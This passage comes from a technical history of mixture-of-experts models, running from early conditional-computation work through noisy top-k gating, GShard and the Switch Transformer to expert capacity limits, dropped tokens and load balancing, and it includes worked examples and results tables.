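By then, other researchers were already looking for ways to run only part of a network. Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning*, argued for this by comparing a model's number of parameters with the computation it uses per input. In an ordinary network, the two are roughly equal, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication per input. A decision tree has a much higher ratio of parameters to computation, because 20 yes-or-no tests in a row can select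 one of about a million endpoints. But trees generalize poorly to inputs far from their training examples, so Cho and Bengio wanted to combine the tree's ratio with a neural network's ability to generalize.

Cho and Bengio proposed, but did not test experimentally, deriving *k* yes-or-no values from the input and using the resulting pattern to look up a layer's weights in a table. With *k* = 10, the table has 1,024 entries, so the layer can store 1,024 times as many weights as an ordinary layer while its main matrix multiplication stays the same size. Since each entry would learn from only a small fraction of the examples, they suggested also storing weights for shorter patterns, which more examples share, and adding these to the weights for the full pattern.

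They suggest that training the gate for the task may be unnecessary. As long as it partitions the inputs reasonably well, training the weights stored for each part might be good enough. The purpose had changed since 1991, when the goal was to find the right division, and a fairly arbitrary division may do for someone who mainly wants more storage.

Learning the division is harder when the gate makes hard choices. Gradient descent depends on small changes in a weight having small effects on the loss. A switch is either on or off, so a slight change in its score usually has no effect and the derivative is zero. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared four ways around this:

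- REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, flips each switch at random with a learned probability and uses the resulting loss to adjust that probability. The estimate is correct on average and needs no derivative through the switch.
- The straight-through method uses the hard switch to compute the output, but calculates the gradient as if the switch had simply passed its input along.
- A noisy rectifier adds random noise to a score and outputs zero if the result is negative. Even a unit that is usually off sometimes comes on, and then it gets an ordinary gradient.
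- A "stochastic times smooth" unit multiplies a random switch by a smooth function of the score, and the gradient goes through the smooth part.

They tested these on MNIST with a layer of 2,000 hidden units, each with its own switch, and trained the switches to be on about 10 percent of the time. All four methods worked, and the straight-through method had the lowest test error, 1.39 percent. The other three had between 1.87 and 1.96 percent, and three comparison networks without random switches had between 1.60 and 1.92 percent.

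The saving in this experiment was theoretical, and the gate would have used up most of it. Computing all 2,000 units takes about 1.57 million multiplications, based on the published dimensions, and computing a tenth of them takes 0.16 million. The gate takes another 1.11 million, so the total falls by only about a fifth. A gate saves much computation only if it requires far less than whatever it switches off, which favors switching large blocks instead of single units.

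In *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models*, Bengio, Bacon and colleagues (2015) switched blocks of 16 to 64 units on or off, trained the switches with REINFORCE, and measured the running time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, their network misclassified 49.7 percent of the test images and took 2.0 seconds to process them all on one processor core. An ordinary network with the same error rate took 8.3 seconds. The speedup required specially written code; with standard code, the switched network took 10.4 seconds. On photographs of house numbers, the best switched network was faster and more accurate than the best ordinary one, with an error rate of 7.3 percent against 9.1 percent. Training took 1.5 to 3 times as long.

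When Bengio, Bacon and colleagues trained on prediction error alone, the network either switched on more and more units or stopped using some of them very early. They controlled the switching with three extra terms in the loss. The first pushed each block to be on for a target share of the examples, and the second pushed each example to use a target share of the blocks. A block that came on at random 6 percent of the time for every image would meet both targets without specializing in anything, so the third term pushed blocks to be firmly on for some examples and firmly off for others.

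### Noisy top-k gating

At Google, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) combined the two lines of research in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They took the stacked mixture from Eigen and colleagues, made it sparse, as Eigen's group had suggested, and used it for conditional computation. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, also co-wrote this one.

Their language models predicted the next word using an expert layer between two LSTM layers, which read text in order and carry a memory from word to word. In the smaller models, each expert took in a vector of 512 numbers, expanded it to 1,024, and compressed it back to 512, using about a million weights. The models added the expert layer's output to that layer's input, so the experts adjusted a running vector, as they do in a transformer.

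The layer's output is the usual weighted sum, $y = \sum_i G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$, with $G(x)_i$ as the gate weight of expert *i*. The gate sets most of these weights to zero in four steps:

1. Multiply the input by a learned matrix $W_g$ to get a score for each expert.
2. Add random noise to each score. A second learned matrix, $W_{noise}$, sets the typical size of the noise for each expert and input.
3. Keep the *k* highest noisy scores and set the rest to minus infinity.
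4. Apply the softmax.

In symbols, with $\epsilon_i$ a random draw from a standard bell curve and Softplus a smooth function that is always positive:

$$H(x)_i = (x W_g)_i + \epsilon_i\,\text{Softplus}\big((x W_{noise})_i\big) \qquad G(x) = \text{Softmax}\big(\text{KeepTopK}(H(x), k)\big)$$

Suppose four experts, A, B, C and D, have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* = 2. Without noise, the gate keeps A and B, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, as in the earlier three-expert example. If noise lowers B's score to 0.8 and raises C's to 0.9, the gate keeps A and C instead, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and C can learn from this input. Noise matters most when scores are close, and it helps spread the work among experts.

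*Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) calls top-k routing the most prevalent way to select experts, though recent descriptions usually apply the softmax before the selection. In the example, a softmax over all four scores gives A and B weights of 0.61 and 0.22. The 2025 paper then divides each weight by their sum, which gives the same weights as before, 0.73 and 0.27. The layer formula in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) omits that division, so the chosen experts' weights add up to less than one.

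### How the gate learns

Shazeer and colleagues train the gate by ordinary gradient descent along with the rest of the model. They use only the gradient through the weights that the gate assigns to the selected experts. Because they don't compute a gradient for the selection itself, they need neither REINFORCE nor a straight-through estimator.

If A returns 10 and B returns 4, as before, the slope of the output is about +1.2 with respect to A's score and −1.2 with respect to B's. The slope for C and D is zero, so this input gives the gate no information about whether C would have done better than B. C's score can change only through inputs on which the gate selects C, changes elsewhere in the network, or the extra losses that Shazeer and colleagues add to keep the experts evenly used.

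They set *k* above 1 because, when only one score is kept, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever its value. The slope is then zero, so the gate learns nothing from the prediction error.

Ignoring the selection leaves jumps in the output. Suppose B and C both have scores very close to 1, and C returns −2, which is 6 less than B returns. When C's score rises just above B's, C replaces B at a weight of 0.27, and the output drops by 0.27 × 6, or about 1.6, although the scores have hardly changed. Shazeer and colleagues call these jumps "theoretically scary" but report that they had not caused problems in practice.

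### Keeping the processors busy

According to Shazeer and colleagues, hardware was one reason earlier work on conditional computation had not shown large gains. Another was that this work had relied on image collections with at most 600,000 examples, which they thought were too few to train a model with billions of parameters.

Dividing a batch among many experts makes graphics processors less efficient, because they work best when they load a set of weights once and apply it to many examples together. If a batch has *b* examples and the gate picks *k* of *n* experts for each, an expert receives about *kb/n* examples. Adding experts makes this number smaller, until the processor spends most of its time loading weights.

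The solution was to pool the batches of all the processors. Each processor kept its own copy of the LSTM layers and the gate and worked on its own share of the text. Each expert was stored on only one processor, and the other processors sent it the words the gate had chosen for it. With *d* processors, an expert receives about *kbd/n* examples. In one experiment, 16 processors handled about 300,000 words at a time, and each word went to 4 of 4,096 experts. That comes to about 290 words per expert, compared with 18 if each processor had worked alone. Pooling also allows experts and processors to be added in proportion without changing the load on each processor.

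The position of the layer also helped. An LSTM has to process words in order, but the expert layer doesn't depend on its own earlier outputs, so it can process all the words in a passage together once the first LSTM has finished. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that putting experts inside the LSTM would make the model more powerful, but then the experts would also have had to process the words in order.

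Pooling creates another problem, because the words' vectors have to travel between processors. A cluster may be able to do thousands of calculations for every number it can send between processors, so an expert has to do a lot of arithmetic for each number it receives or returns. An expert with 512 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 512 outputs does about 1.05 million multiplications and exchanges 1,024 numbers, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. In general, the ratio equals the size of the hidden layer, so a larger hidden layer allows more computation for each number sent.

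These limits determined much of the design. The number and size of the experts depended largely on the machines in 2017, whereas in 1991 they had reflected a guess about the problem, such as how many straight lines it would take to separate the vowels. For layers with very many experts, Shazeer and colleagues brought back a two-level tree, in which a first gate selects groups and a second gate selects experts within each group. On the smaller text collection, the first gate chose among 16 groups because the cluster had 16 processors.

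### What the extra capacity achieved

To isolate the effect of capacity, Shazeer and colleagues trained a series of models that all did roughly 8 to 10 million multiplications per word, not counting the final layer that scores the vocabulary. Four experts ran on each word, however many the layer contained. They compared the models by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 45 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 45 equally likely words.

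| Experts in the layer | Perplexity, 1-billion-word news collection | Perplexity, 100-billion-word news collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (four LSTM layers) | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| 4 | 45.0 | not tested |
| 32 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| 256 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| 1,024 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
| 4,096 | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| 16,384 | not tested | 29.7 |
| 65,536 | not tested | 28.9 |
| 131,072 | not tested | 29.2 |

The two columns come from different texts, so only comparisons within a column mean much. On the smaller collection, 4,096 experts reduced perplexity by 24 percent compared with 4 experts that were always on. Most of that gain came from the first increases in the number of experts, and going from 1,024 to 4,096 helped very little. Extra capacity remained useful at larger sizes on the larger collection, where perplexity fell from 47.0 without experts to 28.9 with 65,536 of them, which gave the model 69 billion parameters.

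Doubling the number of experts again, to 131,072, made the result slightly worse. Shazeer and colleagues suggest that the layer may have become too sparse. With four experts in use at a time, each one's million weights are trained on an average of about 3 million of the 100 billion training words, half as many as before. When the models were trained on only 10 billion words, perplexity stopped improving at 16,384 experts, which fits this explanation.

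After ten passes through the smaller collection, the 4,096-expert model reached 34.1 and the best previously published model 34.7. The new model used 8.9 million multiplications per word, about 6 percent of the earlier model's 151 million. The saving in machine time was smaller. The new model trained for 15 hours on 16 processors and the earlier one for 59 hours on 32, so the new model used about 13 percent of the processor-hours. But the earlier model improved to 30.6 after a hundred passes. To beat that figure in ten passes, Shazeer and colleagues needed a model with 143 million multiplications per word, which reached 28.0.

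Shazeer and colleagues also got good results in translation. In one experiment they used twelve language pairs on which a single ordinary network had done somewhat worse than twelve separate networks. In the terms of the 1991 paper, this looks like interference between tasks. Shazeer and colleagues attributed the gap to size, because twelve networks have twelve times the capacity and twelve times the training. Their single model with expert layers used about half the computation per word, and it beat the ordinary shared network on 11 of the 12 pairs and the separate networks on 8. The experts helped, but the experiment can't show whether they did so by keeping the languages apart or by adding capacity.

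The same uncertainty applies to all the capacity results. They measure how well the model predicts, and a model could predict equally well whether its experts divided the text by subject, by grammar or in a way nobody could name. Shazeer and colleagues found experts that specialized by syntax and meaning, and published sample contexts for three of them, but the case for the design didn't depend on this specialization.

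### What changed from 1991

The equation for combining experts is the same as in the early systems, but each expert does a much smaller part of the task. It returns a correction rather than the name of a vowel. The next LSTM layer and the vocabulary layer still have to turn that correction into a prediction, so nobody can tell by looking at the correction whether it is right.

The early gates chose once for a whole case, such as a vowel or an image, but the gate of Shazeer and colleagues chooses again at every position in the text. A sentence of 20 words therefore involves 80 selections and may use up to 80 different experts. No single expert handles a task in the everyday sense, such as translating a sentence about chemistry. At most, an expert can specialize in what a position in a text requires, given the words before it.

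Training once again uses a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, which Jacobs and colleagues had rejected because it makes experts cooperate. As under the blended loss, training pushes the outputs of all selected experts in the same direction, however close each one was to being right. The size of each push is proportional to the expert's gate weight and no longer depends on the responsibility $h_i$.

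In a simplified example, the layer's output is the final answer, the correct answer is 0, and the loss is squared error. Expert A returns 1 with a gate weight of 0.9, and expert B returns −3 with a weight of 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.6, which is too high, so training pushes both experts downward, and B moves further from the correct answer. Training also raises B's gate score, because more weight on B would bring the sum closer to 0. If the experts stayed as they are, the gate would settle at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, where the sum is 0 although both experts are still wrong individually. Under the 1991 rule, A's responsibility would be 0.998, so the gate would shift toward A, and A would receive nearly all of the correction and move toward 0.

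### How far top-k selection restores competition

Selecting only a few experts for each word restores part of the competition between them. Only the selected experts learn from a word, so words sent to other experts don't interfere with an expert's weights. When 4 of 4,096 experts are active, the four that cooperate change from word to word, which probably limits how closely an expert can adapt to particular others. Shazeer and colleagues found that the gate's choices became more varied on their own as the experts specialized, so they didn't need the third extra loss term that Bengio, Bacon and colleagues had used to encourage variety.

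A top-k gate selects experts by scores it computes before any of them has run. In the 1991 system, every expert ran on every training case, and the one with the best output was trained the most. Training with a top-k gate compares only the selected experts, based on what each adds to the combined output. An expert that didn't run gets no credit, even if it would have handled the word perfectly. An early lead can therefore last, because selected experts improve while the others don't. Adding noise to the scores occasionally lets experts just below the cutoff run, but it does little for those far below.

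Using a single expert per word would remove the cooperation within a layer. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines when a mixture that predicts accurately also gives an accurate estimate of each expert's own function. Experts with similar outputs can be hard to tell apart even when their combined prediction is accurate. According to the paper, experts are easier to distinguish when fewer are active at once, and easiest under top-1 selection. The tradeoff is that a more selective gate also changes how much can be learned from the data about each expert across the full range of inputs. The top-1 result applies to an expert's function only on inputs for which the gate selects that expert.

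Even if an expert were alone in its layer, training would still adjust its correction to suit what the other layers contribute. Unlike the vowel experts that Nowlan and Hinton tested individually, an expert from the 2017 model can't make a prediction without the surrounding layers, and no term in the model's loss requires it to be useful without the other experts it usually runs with.

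## Experts inside transformers: GShard and the Switch Transformer

The 2017 expert layer sat between two LSTM layers, but transformers soon replaced LSTMs in most language systems. Experts fit easily into a transformer because they can replace a feed-forward layer without changing attention. Mesh TensorFlow, a programming library from Google, offered this option in 2018, though without published language results. Two other Google projects then used this design to build much larger models. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, and *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described a language model with 1.6 trillion.

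### One token's path through GShard

GShard is software for splitting a neural network across many chips. The translation model built with it has an encoder, which reads the foreign sentence, and a decoder, which writes the English one. Lepikhin and colleagues replaced every other feed-forward layer in both halves with an expert layer. The largest model had 36 layers in total, with 2,048 experts in each expert layer, and trained on 2,048 cores of TPU v3 chips, which Google designs for neural networks. As in the 2017 system, each core stored its own experts and a full copy of the shared parts. Here, each core held one expert from every expert layer.

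This arrangement is called expert parallelism, and Fedus and colleagues compare it with two older ones. In data parallelism, every core holds all the weights and processes its own share of the text. In model parallelism, each core holds a slice of every large weight matrix, and all the cores process the same text. Expert parallelism gives each core its own text and its own experts, so adding cores adds parameters without using more memory on any one core.

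Suppose a token on core 17 reaches an expert layer. Its vector contains 1,024 numbers.

1. Core 17 computes the gate's scores and applies a softmax, which gives a weight for each of the 2,048 experts. Say expert 5 gets 0.6 and expert 900 gets 0.2, the two highest weights.
2. The gate rescales these two weights so that they add up to one, giving 0.75 and 0.25.
3. Core 17 checks whether both experts still have room, and decides at random whether to use the second one.
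4. Core 17 sends a copy of the vector to each chosen expert's core. All the cores send out their tokens at the same time, in an exchange called all-to-all.
5. Each expert expands the vector to 8,192 values, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 1,024 numbers.
6. A second all-to-all exchange returns the results to core 17, which combines them using the weights 0.75 and 0.25 and adds the sum to the token's residual stream.

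The random choice in step 3 leaves the experts more room for other tokens. An expert with a very small weight hardly changes the output, so the gate uses the second expert with a probability of twice its rescaled weight. Expert 900 runs half the time, and a second expert with a weight of 0.05 would run one time in ten. When the second expert doesn't run, the first one keeps its weight of 0.75.

### Fixed-size batches and local groups

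Chips work fastest when every expert receives the same number of tokens. In *MegaBlocks*, Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) explain that the usual software computes all the experts in a layer with one operation, which performs many matrix multiplications of the same shape at once. The compiler that prepares programs for TPUs also has to know the size of every array before the program starts, but the gate chooses experts only while the program is running.

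Lepikhin and colleagues therefore gave each expert a fixed number of places, called its capacity. If too few tokens arrive, zeros fill the empty places and the chip processes them anyway. If too many arrive, some don't get a place. An extra loss encourages even use of the experts, which keeps tokens from being left out too often.

To enforce the limit, the system must count how many earlier tokens chose the same expert before giving a token a place. The largest model processed about 4 million tokens at a time, and counting them in sequence would have left most of the cores idle. So the system split each batch into groups and counted the tokens in each group in parallel. Each group got an equal share of every expert's capacity, or $2N/(GE)$ places for *N* tokens, *G* groups and *E* experts.

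These shares could be tiny. With one group per core, each group in the largest model would have had about 2,000 tokens and only about two places per expert. If three tokens in a group were routed to the same expert, that expert would not process the third, even if other groups had not filled their places with it.

### A hundred languages

Lepikhin and colleagues trained their models to translate 100 languages into English, using about 13 billion example sentences from the web. They measured quality by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. They measured training computation in core-years, where one core-year is one processor core running for a year.

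| Model | Parameters | Training cost in core-years | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models, one per language | 0.4 billion each | 29 | 30.8 |
| Dense, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | 235.5 | 36.9 |
| 128 experts per layer, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| 128 experts per layer, 36 layers | 37 billion | 6.1 | 39.0 |
| 512 experts per layer, 36 layers | 150 billion | 15.5 | 43.7 |
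| 2,048 experts per layer, 36 layers | 600 billion | 22.4 | 44.3 |

The largest model trained in four days. It had 16 times as many parameters as the 37-billion model and took 3.6 times as much processor time to train. The two models have the same depth and use at most two experts per layer for each token, so they do nearly the same arithmetic per token. Most of the extra processor time must therefore come from spreading the work over more cores. In an expert layer and the transformer layer next to it, the all-to-all exchanges took 16 percent of the running time with 128 experts and 36 percent with 2,048.

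The dense model took more than ten times as much chip time to train as the largest sparse one and translated less well. Skipping experts explains less than a factor of two of this difference. Based on the published dimensions, the 600-billion-parameter sparse model used about 1.4 billion parameters per token, compared with 2.3 billion for the dense model. The dense model trained on a different system, which placed successive groups of layers on different chips, and much of the remaining gap probably reflects how well each system kept its chips busy.

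Adding experts mainly helped languages with plenty of training data. The dense model and the smallest sparse model had almost the same average score, but the dense model did better on languages with little data. Lepikhin and colleagues suggest that these languages benefit from weights shared with other languages, and that splitting a model into more experts reduces the sharing. Separate weights prevent the interference between tasks that was the concern in 1991, but they also stop tasks from helping each other. The comparison can't show that sharing made the difference, because the dense model also had eight times as many layers.

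### One expert per token

The design principle behind the Switch Transformer was to maximize the number of parameters in a transformer in a simple and computationally efficient way. Earlier research had shown that language models improve with more parameters, more data and more computation. Fedus and colleagues hypothesized that more parameters help even when the computation per token stays the same. Like the aim in 2017, this principle does not specify how the experts divide the work.

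The Switch Transformer simplified the design by sending each token to only one expert, which went against earlier advice. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured in 2017 that a gate needs to compare at least two experts to learn, and Ramachandran and Le had found in 2018 that models with many routing layers needed more experts per token in their lower layers.

The 2017 gate needed to select two experts because it applied the softmax only to the scores it kept, and the softmax of a single score is always 1. The Switch gate applies the softmax to all the scores first, then keeps the highest weight unchanged. Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) used the same order for an image model in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* and pointed out that it makes training with one selected expert possible.

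The earlier three-expert example shows why. Experts A, B and C would return 10, 4 and −2, and their softmax weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only A runs, so the output is 0.665 × 10, or 6.65. The slope of the output is about +2.2 with respect to A's score, −1.6 with respect to B's and −0.6 with respect to C's. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers the other two if the right answer is 10, and does the reverse if it is 4.

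In the second case, B's answer would have been exactly right, but the network never computes it. Training also raises C's score, although C's answer of −2 is as far from 4 as A's answer of 10. The gate only learns whether a larger or smaller share of A's output would have helped. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applied to the 2017 gate. They multiplied the gate's input by a little random noise during training so that it would sometimes choose other experts.

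Sending each token to one expert instead of two roughly halves the number of tokens each expert needs room for and reduces the traffic between chips. The aim was speed and simplicity, but the change should also make each expert's contribution easier to study, because the outputs of experts in the same layer are no longer combined for each token.

### Expert capacity and dropped tokens

The Switch Transformer sets the limit for each expert with one formula:

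$$\text{expert capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

The designer chooses the capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens and 8 experts, an even split would give each expert 128 tokens. A capacity factor of 1.25 raises each expert's limit to 160. If the gate sends 200 tokens to one expert, that expert processes 160 and drops the other 40.

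A dropped token skips the expert layer, and its residual stream passes to the next layer unchanged. Later attention and expert layers still process it, and other tokens can still attend to it.

A higher capacity factor means fewer dropped tokens but more wasted computation. In the example, the eight experts have 1,280 places for 1,024 tokens, so at least 256 places stay empty, and the chips multiply zeros for them. If one expert drops 40 tokens, 296 places are empty. Other experts have room for the dropped tokens, but the gate didn't route them there.

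Fedus and colleagues tried to use this spare room. Their method, No-Token-Left-Behind, sent each surplus token to its second-choice expert, then to its third if necessary, but it produced no measurable benefit. They suspect that once a network has learned to associate a token with an expert, sending the token elsewhere can make the result worse.

It is less clear how much dropping tokens matters. Fedus and colleagues report that their models typically dropped under 1 percent of tokens, and that results hardly changed when they lowered the capacity factor from 2.0 to 1.0. Gale and colleagues found a larger effect in models with 64 experts per layer and one expert per token. Compared with a dense model, the experts lowered the loss by 0.15 at a capacity factor of 1 and by 0.26 when no tokens were dropped, but avoiding drops more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers. The two studies'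 models differed in training data and length of training, and the harm from a capacity limit probably also depends on how evenly the gate spreads tokens among the experts.

### Comparisons with dense models and top-2 routing

Fedus and colleagues compared their models with T5, a family of dense transformers from Google. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. A Switch model with 64 experts per layer reached the quality of T5-Base in one seventh of the time, on the same 32 cores and with the same arithmetic per token. It needed 60,000 training steps instead of 450,000. But it had 17 times as many parameters to store, 3.8 billion compared with 223 million. The Switch model was also 2.5 times faster than T5-Large, a dense model that does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token.

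A separate experiment compared one expert per token with two. Each sparse model had 128 experts per layer, and all the models trained on the same hardware. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | Capacity factor | Loss after 100,000 steps | Hours to reach a loss of 1.50 | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | none | 1.731 | not reached | 1,600 |
| T5-Large | none | 1.550 | 131.1 | 470 |
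| Two experts | 2.0 | 1.547 | 68.7 | 840 |
| One expert | 2.0 | 1.554 | 72.8 | 860 |
| Two experts | 1.25 | 1.559 | 80.7 | 790 |
| One expert | 1.25 | 1.553 | 65.0 | 910 |
| Two experts | 1.0 | 1.572 | 80.1 | 860 |
| One expert | 1.0 | 1.561 | 62.8 | 1,000 |
| One expert, larger model | 1.0 | 1.534 | 67.6 | 780 |

Two experts per token did slightly better at the highest capacity factor, and one did better at the lower ones. The model that reached the target fastest used one expert and the lowest capacity factor. But low capacity puts top-2 routing at a disadvantage. Under the Switch formula, a factor of 1.0 provides one place per token, while top-2 routing needs up to two. If the formula also applied to the top-2 models, many tokens could not have used their second expert. The results support using one expert per token when memory and chip time are tight, but they don't show that a second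 expert is useless. The choice between one and two also matters much less than having experts at all. Every sparse model beat T5-Base by at least 0.159, while the one-expert and two-expert versions differed by at most 0.011 at the same capacity factor.

The largest model, Switch-C, had 2,048 experts per layer and 1.6 trillion parameters. It reached a given perplexity four times faster than T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters, on the same computing budget. These gains didn't carry over equally to every task. On a reading comprehension test, Switch-C scored 87.7, while Switch-XXL scored 89.6 with a quarter as many parameters but about ten times as much arithmetic per token.

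Fedus and colleagues also compared models that predicted text equally well. The sparse ones tended to do better on trivia questions, but the largest sparse ones did worse on a set of reasoning tasks. This fits the idea that extra experts mainly store facts, though the researchers say they would need more data to confirm the pattern.

### Keeping training stable

Large sparse models sometimes failed in training, with the loss suddenly shooting up. Lepikhin and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter version of their translation model but left out its results because of numerical problems. They used 32-bit numbers for their main models. A 16-bit format called bfloat16 is faster and halves the traffic between chips, but it rounds much more coarsely. Between 16 and 32, it can only represent multiples of one eighth, so a gate score in that range can be off by a sixteenth, which changes its exponential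 in the softmax by about 6 percent.

Fedus and colleagues used 32-bit numbers only for the calculations inside the gate, which each core does locally, and converted the results back to 16 bits before sending them to other cores. In a test with 32 experts, training entirely in 16 bits failed. The mixed version matched the quality of full 32-bit training (a loss of 1.716 against 1.718) and was as fast as the 16-bit version, processing 1,390 examples per second compared with 1,160 for full 32-bit training.

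The Switch Transformer also started training with smaller random weights, with the usual scale setting cut to a tenth. Early in training, this lowered the average loss from 3.60 to 2.72 and made the results of repeated runs almost identical. During later training on small datasets, dropout randomly switched off 40 percent of the values inside each expert at every step to keep the model from memorizing the examples.

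These measures kept Switch-C stable, but Switch-XXL was still sometimes unstable. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) later confirmed in *ST-MoE* that 32-bit gates were not enough at the largest scales. They added the router z-loss, a penalty on large gate scores. All three test runs with the penalty were stable, compared with four of six without it, and quality improved slightly.

### Distillation into a dense model

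A model with billions of mostly idle parameters is awkward to deploy, so Fedus and colleagues tried distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the predictions of a large one. They used a Switch model with 3.8 billion parameters and a loss of 1.444 to train the dense T5-Base, which has 223 million parameters and reaches a loss of 1.636 without distillation.

Imitation alone closed only 3 percent of the quality gap between the small model and the large one. Copying the attention layers and other shared weights from the large model before training raised this to 20 percent, though copying them without imitation didn't help. The best version also mixed the training targets, with a weight of 0.75 on the correct answers and 0.25 on the large model's predictions. Its loss was 1.580, which closed 29 percent of the gap with about a twentieth of the large model's parameters.

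The share was similar in other tests. The small model kept 37 percent of the gain from a Switch model with 1.1 billion parameters and 28 percent of the gain from one with 14.7 billion. After training on the reasoning tasks, it kept 30 percent. Most of the large models' advantage therefore did not transfer to the small model, at least with this method.

Distillation also removes any division of labor among the experts, because the dense model has no experts. Fedus and colleagues mention another way to shrink a model, which is to find and extract the experts that a particular task uses, but they did not try it. This would work only if the experts were separable.

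### How a batch can change which expert runs

In the 1991 mixtures, the gate weights for a case depended only on that case. A capacity limit makes a token's assignment depend on other tokens too. Riquelme and colleagues describe how the 2017 system, GShard and the Switch Transformer all assign places in the order in which tokens appear in the batch. With two experts per token, the system processes all first choices before any second choices. Among choices of the same rank, an early token with a small gate weight for an expert gets a place before a late token with a large one.

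Whether a token is dropped also depends on which core holds it, because the published Switch code applies the limit separately to the tokens on each core. Suppose the 1,024 tokens in the example are split evenly across eight cores, so that each core holds 128 tokens and can send up to 20 to each expert. If one core has 30 tokens for expert 3 and the other seven have 10 each, the first core drops 10 of its 30, even though the total for expert 3 is only 100, well below its capacity of 160. If the same 100 tokens had been spread evenly over the cores, expert 3 would have processed them all.

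Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) conclude in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when tokens from different inputs compete for places in experts, a model's results are reproducible only for a whole batch, so the same input can produce different outputs in different batches. In a small proof of concept, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that when experts have a capacity limit, other inputs in a batch can change both which expert processes a token and the model's answer. Mixtral's default version has no such limit and is unaffected.

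This weakens the prediction test for a legible division, which requires that a reader can predict from an expert's name which inputs use it. Suppose the name lets a reader predict the gate's first choice perfectly. In the earlier example, the reader would predict that all 200 tokens go to the expert, but only 160 reach it, so the prediction is wrong for one token in five. At the drop rates that Fedus and colleagues report, the error would be under 1 percent, which is negligible.

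Drop rates can be much higher on unfamiliar text. *OpenMoE* (2024), which studied a family of openly released language models, found that the models dropped few tokens from text like their training data, even late in a passage. But they dropped a large share of the later tokens in multilingual text and user instructions, because earlier tokens had filled the experts. Further training on instructions didn't fix this. According to the study, the gate's routing becomes fixed very early in training, so the load is even only for the kind of text used then.

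The same study suggests that dropping tokens may have hurt its chat model, whose score fell from 4.69 in the first turn of a conversation to 3.26 in the second. But the score of TinyLLaMA, a dense model that has no experts to overfill and so drops no tokens this way, fell further, from 4.08 to 2.54. The evidence that tokens were dropped is therefore stronger than the evidence that dropping them caused the poor answers.

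Someone inspecting a model with capacity limits needs a log of which expert processed each token, because the gate's scores are not a reliable record of what ran. Testing a prompt on its own can also mislead, because the prompt may use different experts when it shares a batch with other people's text.

Designers can change which tokens miss out when an expert is full. Riquelme and colleagues gave places first to the tokens with the highest gate weights. This removes the advantage of coming early, but whether an expert processes a token still depends on the other tokens. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) sent surplus tokens to less busy experts in already trained models. For one model, Qwen1.5-MoE-Chat, this improved average performance by 0.9 percent compared with dropping them, whereas in the Switch experiment a substitute expert was no better than none. Rerouting makes an expert's name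 less reliable in a second way, because the expert also processes tokens that the gate would normally have sent elsewhere.

Removing the limit avoids the problem. Gale and colleagues built a system that divides each expert's work into small blocks of a fixed size and gives busy experts more blocks. It drops no tokens, and it trained models up to 40 percent faster than a leading library for sparse models. *OpenMoE* cautions that this works less well when each chip holds only one expert, as in very large models. If there is no limit and experts are not chosen at random, the token's own vector determines which experts the gate uses, so a wrong forecast means that the expert's name described its inputs poorly.

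## Load balancing and its effect on specialization

Without a capacity limit, every token can reach the expert the gate selects, but the gate can end up selecting the same few experts for almost every token. Shazeer and colleagues saw this when they trained their gate on prediction error alone. Developers prevent this problem, usually called expert collapse, with load balancing, which is any method that gives experts roughly equal numbers of tokens. Researchers disagree about whether balancing also keeps experts from specializing.

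### The two costs of collapse

The feedback loop behind collapse resembles the one that left most experts unused in 1991. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces it through the gradient of a top-k gate. The gate stores one vector per expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's vector (the sum of the products of matching entries). After each token, training moves a selected expert's vector along the token's vector by an amount that depends on the expert's gate weight and on how much more its output helped than the average of the selected experts.

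An expert that does slightly better on a token scores higher on similar tokens later. The increase in score is proportional to the expert's gate weight, so for the same advantage, an expert with a weight of 0.6 gains three times as much as one with a weight of 0.2. Experts outside the top *k* learn nothing from the token, so they fall further behind.

Collapse wastes parameters, because the neglected experts stay close to their random starting weights and do nothing useful. It also leaves hardware idle. Suppose eight chips hold one expert each and a batch has 8,000 tokens. With an even split, every chip processes 1,000. If one expert gets 4,000, the layer takes about four times as long, because the other seven chips have to wait for that chip to finish. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) add in *BASE Layers* that the overloaded chip may run out of memory.

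These two problems need different solutions. A developer who kept all the experts on one chip would mostly avoid the second problem but still have the first. Sending every token to a random expert would solve the second completely. It would also train all the experts, but on the same mixture of text, so little would make them differ from one another.

### The importance and load losses of 2017

Shazeer and colleagues added two terms to the training loss. The first concerns an expert's importance, which is the sum of its gate weights over a batch:

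$$L_{\text{importance}} = w_{\text{importance}}\cdot \text{CV}\Big(\sum_{x} G(x)\Big)^2$$

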